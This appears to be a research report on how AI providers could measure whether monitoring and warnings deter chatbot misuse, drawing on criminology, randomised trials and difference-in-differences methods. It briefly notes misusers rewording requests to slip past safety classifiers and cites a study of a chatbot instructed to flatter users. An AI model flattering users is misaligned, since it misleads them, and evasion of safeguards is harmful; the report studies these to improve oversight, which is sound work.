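The simplest remedy is to run the same unchanged classifier over the logs from before and after the new monitoring began. If it detects 30% of attempts in both periods, then in the first example it will detect 300 of the 1,000 attempts before and 210 of the 700 after, which correctly shows a fall of 30%. The provider doesn't need to know what share of attempts the classifier detects, only that the share has stayed the same. The classifier should score only what users type, because a new model's answers can change the score even when users' behaviour hasn't changed.

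This fails if misusers adapt. For example, if they disguise their requests better and the classifier recognises only 20% of them in the second period, it will flag 140 and misuse will seem to have fallen by 53%. As a check, the provider can also run its newest classifier over the old logs. If the two classifiers show different trends, misusers have probably changed what they ask for or how they ask for it.

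The old logs may no longer exist, because Anthropic deletes Fable traffic after 30 days in almost all cases. To compare one year with the next, it would have to run the unchanged classifier as the traffic arrives and keep the daily counts. There may be even less data to study from business customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports on new protections that Anthropic describes as equivalent to keeping no data, while still allowing it to police malicious use.

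Human reviewers could instead label a random sample of all conversations, whether or not the software flagged them. New detectors can't distort this measure, but misuse is rare. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 30% fall, reviewers would need to find about 150 cases in the first sample. If one conversation in 100,000 were misuse, they would have to read 15 million from each period. The provider could cut the work by having them read every suspicious conversation and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each case they found among the rest would then count as 10,000, so the estimate would depend heavily on whether they happened to find one or two.

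Reviewers also can't always tell what a user intends. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an overdue payment. The user might be running a scam, or might feel awkward asking an associate who owes them money.

A third remedy comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose detector A finds 200 attempts, detector B finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists. B found 15% of the attempts that A had found. If B finds 15% of all attempts, its 150 imply a total of 1,000:

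total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

This works only if the detectors are independent, so that an attempt found by A is no more or less likely than any other to be found by B. Two classifiers trained on similar data will both catch clumsy misusers and miss careful ones. If the overlap were 60 for that reason, the estimate would drop to 500. Detectors that look for different things make the estimate too high instead. Of Anthropic's child-safety reports for early 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown images. These two methods are meant to find different material, so a small overlap between them would not show how much both had missed.

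Tips from outside depend less on the provider's own monitoring. Anthropic lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside its own tools, and its September report includes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that it found after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. A provider could check what share of such tips concern accounts its software had already flagged, but it would have to do so before investigators acted on a tip and built new detectors from it. Tips are also few, and they are more likely to concern operations that are visible from outside.

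The last remedy is to use data that the provider doesn't produce. Victims of fraud, for example, can report losses whether or not a classifier flagged the misuse. But they rarely know whether the fraudster used AI, let alone which model, and many never report the crime. The provider can't easily fill the gap. Anthropic, for instance, says it can no longer observe an influence operation once the operation goes live.

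Incident databases may not be independent of AI providers' monitoring, because they can draw on what providers publish. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs an online monitor of harm involving AI. One entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), is based on Anthropic's study of the 832 accounts. Verizon's annual report on data breaches also used part of that analysis. If better monitoring leads providers to publish more, such sources will record more incidents even as misuse falls.

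Black-market prices for AI access are another possible measure. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen keys and login sessions to resellers. If monitoring made misusers afraid to use their own accounts, they might pay more for somebody else's, which would raise the price. The price would also rise if more people took up AI-assisted crime, or if legitimate customers guarded their keys better. Sellers may also misrepresent what they sell. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude was secretly supplying a different model and stealing its buyers' passwords.

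### Denmark's DNA database

Criminologists have found a way to estimate deterrence and detection separately without first knowing the total amount of crime. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, studied a Danish reform of May 2005. Before the reform, the police could add suspects to the national DNA database only in a few very serious types of case. Afterward, they could add anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The chance that a charged man's profile was added rose from 4% to almost 40% by October.

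Anker and colleagues compared men aged 18 to 30 whom the police charged in the two years before the reform with men charged in the two years after. They left out the summer of 2005, when short-staffed police departments were slow to apply the new rules. The sample covered 38,674 men and 66,911 charges. They argue that the reform changed who was registered but nothing else that affected reoffending, so any sudden change in later convictions should be due to registration. They estimate that registration cut a man's chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%.

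Convictions include only recorded cases, though, and a DNA database also helps the police catch people, so convictions can understate deterrence. In an early draft of an American study, Doleac (2012) found that violent offenders in DNA databases were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders who were not, and thought that better detection was outweighing deterrence. In a later version, Doleac treated the estimates for registered offenders as lower bounds on deterrence because the databases also made detection more likely.

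The Danish study gets around this by using the time that a laboratory takes. The police could expect to wait up to four weeks for a DNA result. If they charged someone within three weeks of the crime, a match in the database almost certainly had not led them to him. A fall in these fast cases must therefore come from deterrence, while the slow cases reflect both deterrence and better detection. In symbols,

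F = π × p × D

S = (1 − π) × p × D + E

where F and S are the changes in convictions from fast and slow charges, p is the share of crimes that the police solve without the database, and π is the share of solved crimes that they solve within three weeks. D is the change in the number of crimes, and E is the number of extra convictions that result from better detection. Solving for the two unknowns gives

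D = F ÷ (π × p)

E = S − F × (1 − π) ÷ π

Danish police solved 39.9% of crimes (p), and 62.3% of those within three weeks (π). Over three years, the published estimates imply that registration cut convictions from fast charges by about 0.13 per man. Dividing by 0.399 × 0.623 gives a reduction of 0.52 crimes per man, from 1.63. If deterrence had been the only effect, convictions from slow charges would have fallen by about 0.08 per man. They hardly changed, so better detection must have added about 0.08 convictions per man (the study's own figure is 0.077). Total convictions fell by about 20% while crime fell by 32%, so measuring only convictions would have missed more than a third of the deterrent effect.

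From the same numbers, Anker and colleagues calculate that a 1% relative increase in the chance of detection, for example from 40% to 40.4%, reduces crime by 2.7%. The estimate is for young men with a recent criminal charge who knew that the police had their DNA, so it would be a mistake to apply it to chatbot users.

The method assumes that registration deters crimes equally whether the police would solve them quickly or slowly. If the two effects differed by 20%, the 2.7% would become 2.4% or 2.9%. Removal could also have contributed if the database put more men in prison, but adjusting for time in prison barely changed the results. The method also assumes that offenders did not become harder to catch in other ways. Anker and colleagues think few criminals could clean a crime scene of DNA, because people shed skin cells constantly. As an outside check, they looked at all crimes reported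 in Denmark, whether or not the police had caught anyone. Reports fell by about 5% after the reform, which fits their result, although other changes in the country could have contributed.

### What an AI version would need

An AI provider would need one detector that the new monitoring does not change. Suppose the provider's automatic filter always catches 10% of attempts within seconds, and a slower review of whole accounts finds some of the rest. The provider then expands the slower review and tells its users. The numbers below are invented, and they add up to the recorded cases from the start of this section.

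| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (unknown to the provider) | 1,000 | 700 |
| Caught by the unchanged filter | 100 | 70 |
| Caught only by the slow review | 100 | 210 |
| All recorded cases | 200 | 280 |

The number of attempts the filter catches falls by 30%, the same as the true fall in attempts. The provider needs the 10% figure only to turn this percentage into a number of attempts, and it could estimate that figure by planting test prompts. The provider would have to record when each attempt happened and which detector found it first. It would also have to stop updating the filter during the study, which may be hard to justify if attackers find a weakness in it.

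Adaptation is a bigger threat here than it was in Denmark, because a chatbot user can reword a request in seconds, whereas a burglar can't stop shedding skin. Wording that gets past a reviewer may also get past the filter, which would then catch fewer requests even if nobody had stopped attempting misuse.

Denmark also has a population register, which let the researchers follow the same men for years and find their convictions anywhere in the country. A provider sees only its own service, and a banned user who comes back under another name looks like one who has stopped. Counting only each verified person's first attempt would keep bans from lowering the figures, but it would not measure repeat offending.

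### Who outside the companies can obtain the data

Nearly all of these methods need logs that only the provider holds. Nicholas, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, found in August 2024 that AI companies let outsiders test their products for flaws but gave them no information about how people used those products. He proposed that users could donate their chat histories, companies could publish summary statistics, or researchers could get direct access under privacy protections. Donations would be close to useless for studying deterrence, since a person planning a fraud is unlikely to share the evidence.

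Companies have published more statistics since then, partly because of legal requirements. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies figures on rule enforcement in parts of its Claude service. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) cites an estimate from the company's stock-market listing documents that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Both sources cover only violations that Anthropic knows about or can estimate, so they have the same detection problem as ban counts.

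Governments can obtain users' conversations, but usually only those of people they already suspect. Anthropic explains that US agencies can demand the content of particular accounts in national security cases. It reports between 0 and 99 national security demands for 2024, including those for limited identity information. Conversations obtained this way may help to convict a suspect, but estimating how much misuse there is requires a random sample that includes people nobody suspects.

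Direct access therefore depends on the company's consent, unless a law requires the company to grant it. Nicholas mentions a less intrusive form, in which the company runs queries on a researcher's behalf. For a study of deterrence, an outside team could write the classifier and the sampling plan, and the company could run them on its own computers and return only the counts. The team could plant test conversations without telling the company which ones they were, then check that the results included them.

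## Running a randomised test of warnings and monitoring notices

A provider that decides who sees a warning can create its own comparison group by randomly choosing half of its accounts to see the new notice. Suppose 1,000 of the service's ten million users would attempt fraud in the next month. Even though the provider can't identify them, about 500 will land in each half, usually between 470 and 530. Their skills, motives and fear of the police will also be spread about equally. A new model or an alarming news story that month will reach both halves. If users without the notice make 500 attempts and users with it make 400, then 500 is a good estimate of how many attempts the notified users would have made without the notice.

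The trial measures only what the new notice adds, because users who don't receive it are still monitored, and many of them know or suspect it. This added effect could be much smaller than the effect of monitoring as a whole. To measure the whole effect, a provider would have to switch monitoring off for a random half of its users and convince them that it had done so, which no responsible provider would do.

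A provider can randomise four things. The first is a notice telling users that staff review chats. People see it before they have done anything, so it can produce general deterrence. The second is a warning after a flagged request, which tests specific deterrence because it reaches only people who have already tried. The third is the stated chance of review. The provider could tell some users it is 1 in 1,000 and others 1 in 100, as long as it then reviews chats at those rates. The fourth is the actual chance of review, which the provider can raise without announcing it to learn how much deterrence depends on catching people and how much on telling them about the review.

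### Warning banners on decoy computers

The closest experiments on hackers used honeypots, which are computers that researchers set up for intruders to attack. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two such trials, in which some computers showed a warning banner once an intruder had broken in and the others did not. One trial recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the other recorded 3,768 on 502.

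The banner made intrusions shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or make intrusions less frequent. For repeated intrusions, the effect was weaker on computers with a fast connection, which may have been more valuable to the intruders. Criminologists call such shortening restrictive deterrence, and it corresponds to adaptation here. A shorter intrusion may do less damage, but a chatbot user can still get a harmful answer in a shorter session.

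Maimon and colleagues randomised computers rather than people. One intruder could have seen the banner on one machine and remembered it when breaking into another that had none, which would make the banner's effect look smaller than it was. Intrusions by the same person also resemble each other, so 3,768 intrusions provide less information than they would if each were by a different person. A chatbot trial that randomised accounts would have both problems.

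Later trials found effects in some groups and not in others. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) tested a surveillance banner, the nearest thing to a monitoring notice, in *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*. They found that it made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first intrusions, and called the support for deterrence "modest". Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that a banner reduced certain commands among intruders with limited privileges, but not among those who had taken full control of the machine. Steinmetz (2017) points out in *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* that most of the intruders had full control.

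Threats may even backfire. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2014 study by Hattie Jones that tested three banners on a network outside America. Intruders who saw a moral appeal typed fewer commands, while those who saw a legal threat or a vague one typed more. These studies compare many outcomes and subgroups, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. The finding that intrusions became shorter is better supported than the rest because it comes from two experiments.

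### Warning messages on a decoy website

A message shown before an offence can prevent more than one shown later. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) reports a trial on a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 participants were men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter the site without knowing it was fake. One group went straight to the landing page. Another first saw a text warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and a third saw the same text with an animation.

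Without a warning, 60% of participants tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who saw the text and 38% of those who also saw the animation. The text alone therefore reduced attempts by 17 percentage points, or 28%. The five-point difference between the two warnings could easily be chance in a trial of this size. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, counts both this trial and an earlier one with a decoy "barely legal" pornography site, and rates such messages as effective.

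This trial is the best reason to expect OpenAI's ChatGPT warnings to work. But it doesn't establish that fear of detection turned the men away. The message told them about the law, which some may not have known, and it may have made others ashamed. The researchers also observed only their own site, so a man who left might have gone to a real one. Many participants had probably arrived out of curiosity or on impulse, and may have been easier to put off than someone who has spent weeks planning a fraud.

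### Letters that threaten a tax audit

Tax authorities can test perceived risk more directly, because they can tell people how likely an audit is. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves.

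Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. People audited the year before also reported more, presumably because the audit had raised their estimate of the risk. The trial therefore found both general and specific deterrence, and linked general deterrence to p in the formula from the first section.

Even so, NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the low overall rate of tax evasion largely to third parties also reporting people's income to the tax authority. Such reporting makes cheating difficult, which is closer to blocking it than to deterring it. The threat also came from an authority that knew who the taxpayers were and could make them pay, unlike an AI provider writing to the holder of a throwaway account.

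### Students who learn that they have been caught

Students who cheat resemble people who misuse chatbots in some ways. Both work online, often think nobody is checking, and risk a penalty from an institution rather than from the police. In the courses that Daniel Dench and Theodore Joyce studied, the syllabus already warned that the software could detect copied spreadsheets. According to the trial's registration, *Nudging to Curb Online Cheating*, more than 10% of students copied anyway.

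Dench and Joyce (2022), in *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, ran a randomised test of a reminder to students and found that it had little effect. When they told students who had copied that they had been caught and were now on a watch list, later attempts fell by at least 65%. According to Georgia Tech's *In Online Courses, Catching Cheaters May be More Effective Than Warning Them*, the researchers couldn't confirm that students had read the reminder, or separate the effect of the second message from that of caught students talking to their friends.

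A student who cheats once may not cheat again even without a warning, so the test has to compare caught students who are warned with caught students who aren't. Humbert and Lambin (2023), in *Distance Exams*, made this comparison at a French business school during the 2020 lockdown. They compared the code that 644 students had submitted in a test, identified 230 as probable cheats, and told a random half of these that they were on a watch list. All students received a general reminder of the rules and penalties.

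About 14% of the students who had not cheated in the test cheated in the final exam. Compared with this group, students who had cheated in the test and received no warning were 25% to 30% more likely to cheat in the exam, while those who had been warned were slightly less likely to. Some students also began cheating in more sophisticated ways. Humbert and Lambin had prepared for this by giving students slightly different versions of the same question, so that anyone who copied would give the right answer to somebody else's version. A provider could likewise keep one detector secret and use it only to measure results.

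These two trials suggest that a personal warning after a flagged request will deter more misuse than a general notice at sign-up. The Danish letters complicate this because they had an effect on people who had not been caught. But like the watch-list messages, each letter was addressed to one person and named a particular consequence, and few notices in a chatbot's terms of use do either.

### Trials with users of AI

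Researchers do not seem to have published a trial in which they told a random selection of a chatbot's users that the provider reviews their chats and then counted misuse attempts. The closest studies are of workers, survey takers and volunteers, whose use of AI was legal and at worst went against someone's wishes.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, provides the best evidence that people change how they use AI when someone can see it. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help choose the 30% of workers to invite back at double the pay. In one randomly chosen group, the evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy. In another, the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this.

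Workers switched to the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could not see them do so and in 26.2% when the evaluator could, a relative fall of about 14%. Their accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 76.4%. The effect persisted in a third group, where workers knew the evaluator had been assured of their good record. Workers had some reason to worry about being seen using AI, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate others, they penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

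Nobody in this experiment was doing anything wrong, so it measured a chilling effect. The evaluator also had power over the worker's next job, whereas most chatbot users will never hear from a reviewer. Still, the experiment gives providers a reason to measure lawful use in any trial of monitoring notices, since a notice that discourages fraudsters may also discourage people with embarrassing medical questions.

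The studies of survey takers are harder to interpret. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave different versions of a survey to 250 people on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk and looked for signs of AI-written answers, such as pasted text. They found none among 50 people on Prolific who were asked not to use AI. But fewer than 10% of people on Prolific used AI anyway, which is at most four in a group of 50. If the request had no effect, a split of four users to none between two groups of that size would still arise by chance about 12% of the time.

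The study's consent form told everyone that the researchers would record what they typed and where they clicked, yet more than 80% of those on Mechanical Turk appeared to use AI. Every version of the survey came with this notice, so the study can't show what effect it had. It does show that people can agree to detailed recording and then behave as if nobody will look, at least when no one has forbidden the behaviour or threatened a penalty.

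*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested a warning inside a chatbot tool. Twenty-one volunteers wrote short opinion pieces with an AI assistant, and 12 of them saw a yellow banner warning that an AI detector would analyse their text. The warned writers spent longer on the task, but most people in both groups pasted the chatbot's text almost unchanged. On a similarity scale where 1 means an exact copy, the median was 0.953 with the warning and 0.978 without it.

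Tabach also asked 251 judges which of two texts a human had written, and they chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. He reports this as statistically significant, but his test treats 1,999 judgements as independent when they concern only 41 texts. Leaving out one warned writer, who had never messaged the chatbot, roughly halves the effect. He alternated people between the groups in order of arrival instead of assigning them at random, and the warning carried no penalty. The study is too small to show whether monitoring notices work.

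Users may also notice and believe a banner without changing their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a trial in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Banners warning about such flattery changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on their view of the dispute. The trial did not involve monitoring, but it suggests that providers should measure beliefs and behaviour separately.

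Two other experiments are useful mainly for their design. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine combinations of requests not to use AI and obstacles to using it, such as disabled copying and pasting. Crossing the two let them separate the effect of asking people not to use AI from the effect of making it harder to use. According to Xu and Malkin, the measures reduced AI use but did not eliminate it.

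*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a registered trial with about 4,000 survey takers. It comes closer to testing deterrence because some participants face a monetary penalty for using AI. The trial is due to run until 31 December 2026 and has no posted results. The registered plan combines the penalty with a moral appeal in a single condition, so if AI use falls, it may be impossible to tell whether people responded to the penalty or the appeal.

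### Designing a trial on a chatbot

A provider could improve on all of these by running a trial with its own users. It would set the ethical limits first, because they constrain the rest of the design. The trial may only add notices or extra review to the existing protection, so dangerous requests stay blocked and the usual bans and police referrals continue for everyone. An independent board should approve the trial and be able to stop it, for instance if a warning increases misuse, as the legal threat did in Jones's study. The notices must be true. A user whose conduct suggests an imminent danger to someone leaves the trial and gets the normal emergency response.

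It is best to randomise people rather than accounts, because one person can hold several accounts. Suppose each group contains 100 misusers, and the notice stops none of them but leads 20 to switch to second accounts in the other group, which doesn't see it. The provider would count 80 misusers with the notice and 120 without, and would report a fall of a third although the notice had deterred no one. To prevent this, the provider can link accounts that share a verified identity, payment card or phone number before the trial starts, and assign each set of linked accounts to a single group. It could also restrict the trial to users with verified identities, but the result would then apply only to them.

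The provider needs four arms to separate the effect of review from the effect of telling people about it. The table gives invented numbers of misuse attempts in arms of equal size.

| | No new notice | Notice that staff review chats |
|---|---|---|
| Usual review | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Added review | 4,800 | 3,800 |

The notice reduces attempts by 10% with the usual amount of review and by 21% with added review, perhaps because more users then receive a personal warning and believe the notice. Added review alone reduces attempts by only 4%, and some of that may come from bans rather than deterrence. A trial with just two arms, one with neither measure and one with both, would show a 24% fall, but the provider could not tell how much of it came from the notice, the added review, or the combination.

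People may also respond to the tone of a notice rather than to the threat in it. One way to test this is to add an arm whose notice offers help and doesn't mention detection. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) describes a trial that compared the two kinds of notice among 474 young men trying to enter a decoy pornography site.

Misuse should be measured with a detector that works identically in every arm and uses no information from the added review (see the section on measuring misuse). Staff who label conversations should not know which arm a user is in. The provider should also ask a random sample of users from each arm how likely they think misuse is to be detected. If the notice didn't change their answers, it didn't raise perceived risk, so a failure to reduce misuse is weak evidence about deterrence.

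The analysis has to count all users in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even if they ignored the notice or left the service. People who read the notice to the end are probably more careful than average, so comparing only them with all the users who never got one would undo the randomisation. For the same reason, a provider testing warnings after flagged requests should randomise users when the flag occurs, then compare flagged users who see the warning with flagged users who see only the ordinary refusal.

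The trial should last twelve months, as in the template, and report results for each month in case the effect wears off. Humbert and Lambin question whether warnings would stay credible if students received them often. A provider could test this by repeating the notice every month for some users and showing it only once to others.

Over a year, users will also talk. If those without the notice hear about it and become more careful, the difference between the arms shrinks and the trial understates deterrence. The provider can reduce this by assigning whole cities or organisations instead of individuals. People in the same city resemble one another, however, so this requires a larger sample, by a factor of

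1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of accounts in each city and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike they are than accounts from different cities. With 100,000 accounts per city, a ρ of only 0.00001 doubles the sample.

The provider can also measure how much news of the notice spreads between users. It could show the notice to 10% of users in some cities and 90% in others, then compare misuse among the users who were not shown it. If those users misuse the model less in the 90% cities, they have probably heard about the notice from others. A trial can measure little of the general deterrence that works through publicity, because a national news story reaches users in every city.

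### How many accounts a trial needs

Trials of AI use in surveys can be small because the behaviour is common. Buschmann (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, planned for 150 people per arm and expected that to be enough to detect differences of about 6 to 8 percentage points. Serious misuse of a chatbot is so rare that a warning or monitoring notice could not reduce it by even one percentage point.

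For two arms of equal size, the number of accounts needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the share of accounts that attempt misuse during the trial without the notice, and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, which means a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

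If the misuse rate is 1 per 10,000 accounts a month and a notice reduces it by 20%, then p₁ is 0.0001, p₂ is 0.00008, and the difference is 0.00002. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.00018 ÷ 0.0000000004, or about 3.5 million accounts per arm for a one-month trial. The table shows how the required number changes with the misuse rate and the size of the effect.

| Accounts attempting misuse per month | Accounts per arm to detect a 20% fall | Accounts per arm to detect a 50% fall |
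|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 350,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.5 billion | 470 million |

The large providers could manage 3.5 million accounts per arm. At a misuse rate of 1 in 10 million, the two arms together would need 7 billion accounts, a number equal to most of the world's population.

A trial's ability to detect an effect depends on how many misusers it observes. In every row, detecting a 20% fall takes about 350 misusers in the arm without the notice and 280 in the other. If the detector finds only 10% of misusers, a trial at the 1-in-10,000 rate needs 35 million accounts per arm instead of 3.5 million. If only half the users read the notice, a 20% effect on readers becomes a 10% effect overall, which raises the requirement from 3.5 million accounts per arm to about 15 million. Running the trial for a year could reduce it to 300,000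 if different people attempt misuse each month, but hardly helps if the same few people are responsible every month.

A trial of warnings after a flagged request needs far fewer people, because everyone in it has already tried once. If 30% of flagged users would try again within a month and the warning reduces this to 24%, about 860 users per arm are enough to detect the difference. A provider could run this trial in weeks, but it would measure only specific deterrence, the effect on people who have already been flagged.

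### When nobody attempts misuse

For the rarest kinds of misuse, a trial will often record no attempts in either arm, and little can be concluded from that. By the rule of three, if none of n accounts attempts misuse, the true rate could still reasonably be as high as about 3 ÷ n. When each account has a probability p of attempting misuse, the chance of seeing no attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3 ÷ n when n is large. For Xu and Malkin's 50 survey takers, the rule means that the true share of AI users could have been as high as 6%.

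Suppose that 3.5 million users see a monitoring notice and none attempts to plan a mass killing during the month. The true rate could still be as high as 0.86 per million, almost nine times the 1 in 10 million in the table. Even if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10 million and the notice deterred nobody, the trial would have a 70% chance of recording no attempts. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10 million, the provider would need 30 million accounts with no attempts and a detector that would have caught every one. With a detector that catches one attempt in ten, it would need 300 million accounts. Even that result would show only that such attempts are rare among users who see the notice. To tell whether the notice is the reason, the provider would have to compare them with the other arm, which would probably also record no attempts.

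## Using policy changes as natural experiments

Only the provider can run a trial, and even a trial cannot keep a national news story from reaching half the users. Outside researchers mostly have to study changes that have already happened. When a company begins monitoring one product but not another, or one country before its neighbours, the unmonitored users can serve as a comparison group. Economists call this a natural experiment. The usual method of analysis is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in misuse in the monitored group with the change in the comparison group over the same period.

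### A worked example

Suppose a company starts monitoring one product and leaves a second one as it was. The numbers are invented.

| | Monthly attempts before | Monthly attempts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product that begins monitoring | 500 | 300 | −200 (−40%) |
| Product without monitoring | 400 | 360 | −40 (−10%) |

Attempts fell from 500 to 300 on the monitored product and by 10% on the unmonitored one. If attempts on the monitored product would also have fallen by 10% without monitoring, there would have been 450 (500 × 0.9). The estimated effect of monitoring is therefore a reduction of 150 attempts, or 33% of 450, rather than the 200 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

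The textbook version subtracts instead:

(300 − 500) − (360 − 400) = −160

This implies 460 attempts without monitoring and a fall of 35%. The two answers differ because the first assumes both products would have lost the same percentage of their attempts, while the second assumes they would have lost the same number. The answers would agree if both products had started with the same number of attempts.

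The two versions give similar answers here, but the subtraction version can give absurd ones when the products differ in size. If the second product had gone from 4,000 attempts to 3,600, which is also a 10% fall, the percentage version would still give 150. The subtraction version would imply that the first product would have lost 400 of its 500 attempts anyway, and that monitoring had *raised* misuse by 200. For products of different sizes, the percentage version usually makes more sense, and researchers get it by analysing the logarithm of the counts.

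With many products and many months, researchers fit an equation:

attempts on product i in month t = aᵢ + bₜ + β × Mᵢₜ + error

Here aᵢ is the product's usual level, bₜ is whatever affects all the products in that month, and Mᵢₜ is 1 if the product has monitoring that month and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of the effect is β.

### How the comparison can go wrong

The method assumes parallel trends: without monitoring, the two groups would have changed alike. This is hard to believe for AI products because they change so often. Suppose the monitored product also received a better model that month, which made 20% more people want to misuse it. Without monitoring, it would have had 540 attempts, so monitoring prevented 240 attempts rather than the estimated 150. If the comparison product had received the better model instead, the estimate would be too high. Without the new model, that product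 would have had 300 attempts instead of 360, a fall of a quarter. Applying the same fall to the monitored product gives 375 attempts, so monitoring prevented only 75, half the estimate.

Companies also tend to announce a policy before it starts. If some misusers stop when they read the announcement, the last month before the change might have 400 attempts instead of 500. A researcher who used that month as the baseline would predict 360 without monitoring and find a fall of only 60. Other people might rush to submit requests before the policy starts, which would make the later fall look too big. The simplest precaution is to count the policy as starting on the day of the announcement, or to leave out the weeks between the announcement and the start.

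Monitoring must also have no effect on the comparison group. As in a randomised trial, monitoring looks more effective than it is if misusers move to the comparison group, and less effective if fear of monitoring spreads to it. The next section shows how to correct the example for misusers who move.

A less obvious problem arises when products start monitoring at different times. *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that the equation above then compares products that start later partly with products that already have monitoring. Suppose two products would each have stayed at 500 attempts a month without monitoring. Product A starts monitoring in January and falls to 400, then to 300 from July as word spreads. Product B starts in July and falls from 500 to 400. Both products fell by 100 between the first and second halves of the year, so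 comparing them shows no effect, even though monitoring was preventing attempts on both. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each product only with products that have not started monitoring yet.

### Testing the assumptions

Nobody can check directly whether the trends would have stayed parallel without the policy change, but researchers can check whether they were parallel beforehand. An event-study plot shows the gap between the two groups in every month, measured against the gap in the last month before the change. The points before the change should lie close to zero. The points after it show whether the effect came at once, grew or wore off. Flat early points are reassuring only if the estimates are precise. With a few dozen attempts a month, the plot could look flat even if misuse had already begun to fall faster in one group.

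A placebo test repeats the analysis in a case where monitoring should have no effect. The researcher might pretend that monitoring began six months earlier, or look at requests for recipes instead of requests for help with fraud. If an effect appears there too, the main result is suspect.

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth's *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023) proposes a way to allow for trends that are not exactly parallel. The researcher measures how far the trends diverged before the change, then calculates how much worse the divergence would have to become afterward to explain the result. In the subtraction version of the example, suppose the gap between the products never moved by more than 20 attempts from one month to the next before monitoring. If it could drift by up to 20 a month after monitoring began, the effect in the first month would lie between 140 and 180,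 before allowing for random error. By the eighth month the drift could have reached 160, enough to account for the whole estimate. A claim about the first weeks is therefore easier to defend than one about a full year, which is a problem because deterrence may take a year to wear off.

### Police guards in Buenos Aires

The best-known natural experiment on visible policing followed the bombing of a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires on 18 July 1994, which destroyed the building and killed 85 people. The government then posted police officers around the clock at Jewish and Muslim institutions. It chose these locations because of the risk of terrorism, so the extra policing did not depend on how much ordinary crime each street had.

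In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) compared car thefts from April to December on 37 blocks that received guards with thefts on 839 other blocks in the same three neighbourhoods. According to the abstract, thefts on the guarded blocks fell by 75% relative to the rest. There was little or no effect beyond the guarded block. Deterrence seemed the natural explanation, because a guard who stands in one place makes few arrests.

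Donohue, Ho and Leahy, in a chapter also called *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, reanalysed the data and found that thefts had risen on the unguarded blocks. They divided these into near blocks, up to three blocks from a guard, and far blocks. They then compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with identical theft records before the attack. Thefts on the guarded blocks did not change detectably relative to the far ones (a fall of 0.014 a month per block, with a standard error of 0.017). Thefts on the near blocks rose by 0.061. Most of the original result could therefore have come from the rise in thefts on the unguarded blocks used for comparison.

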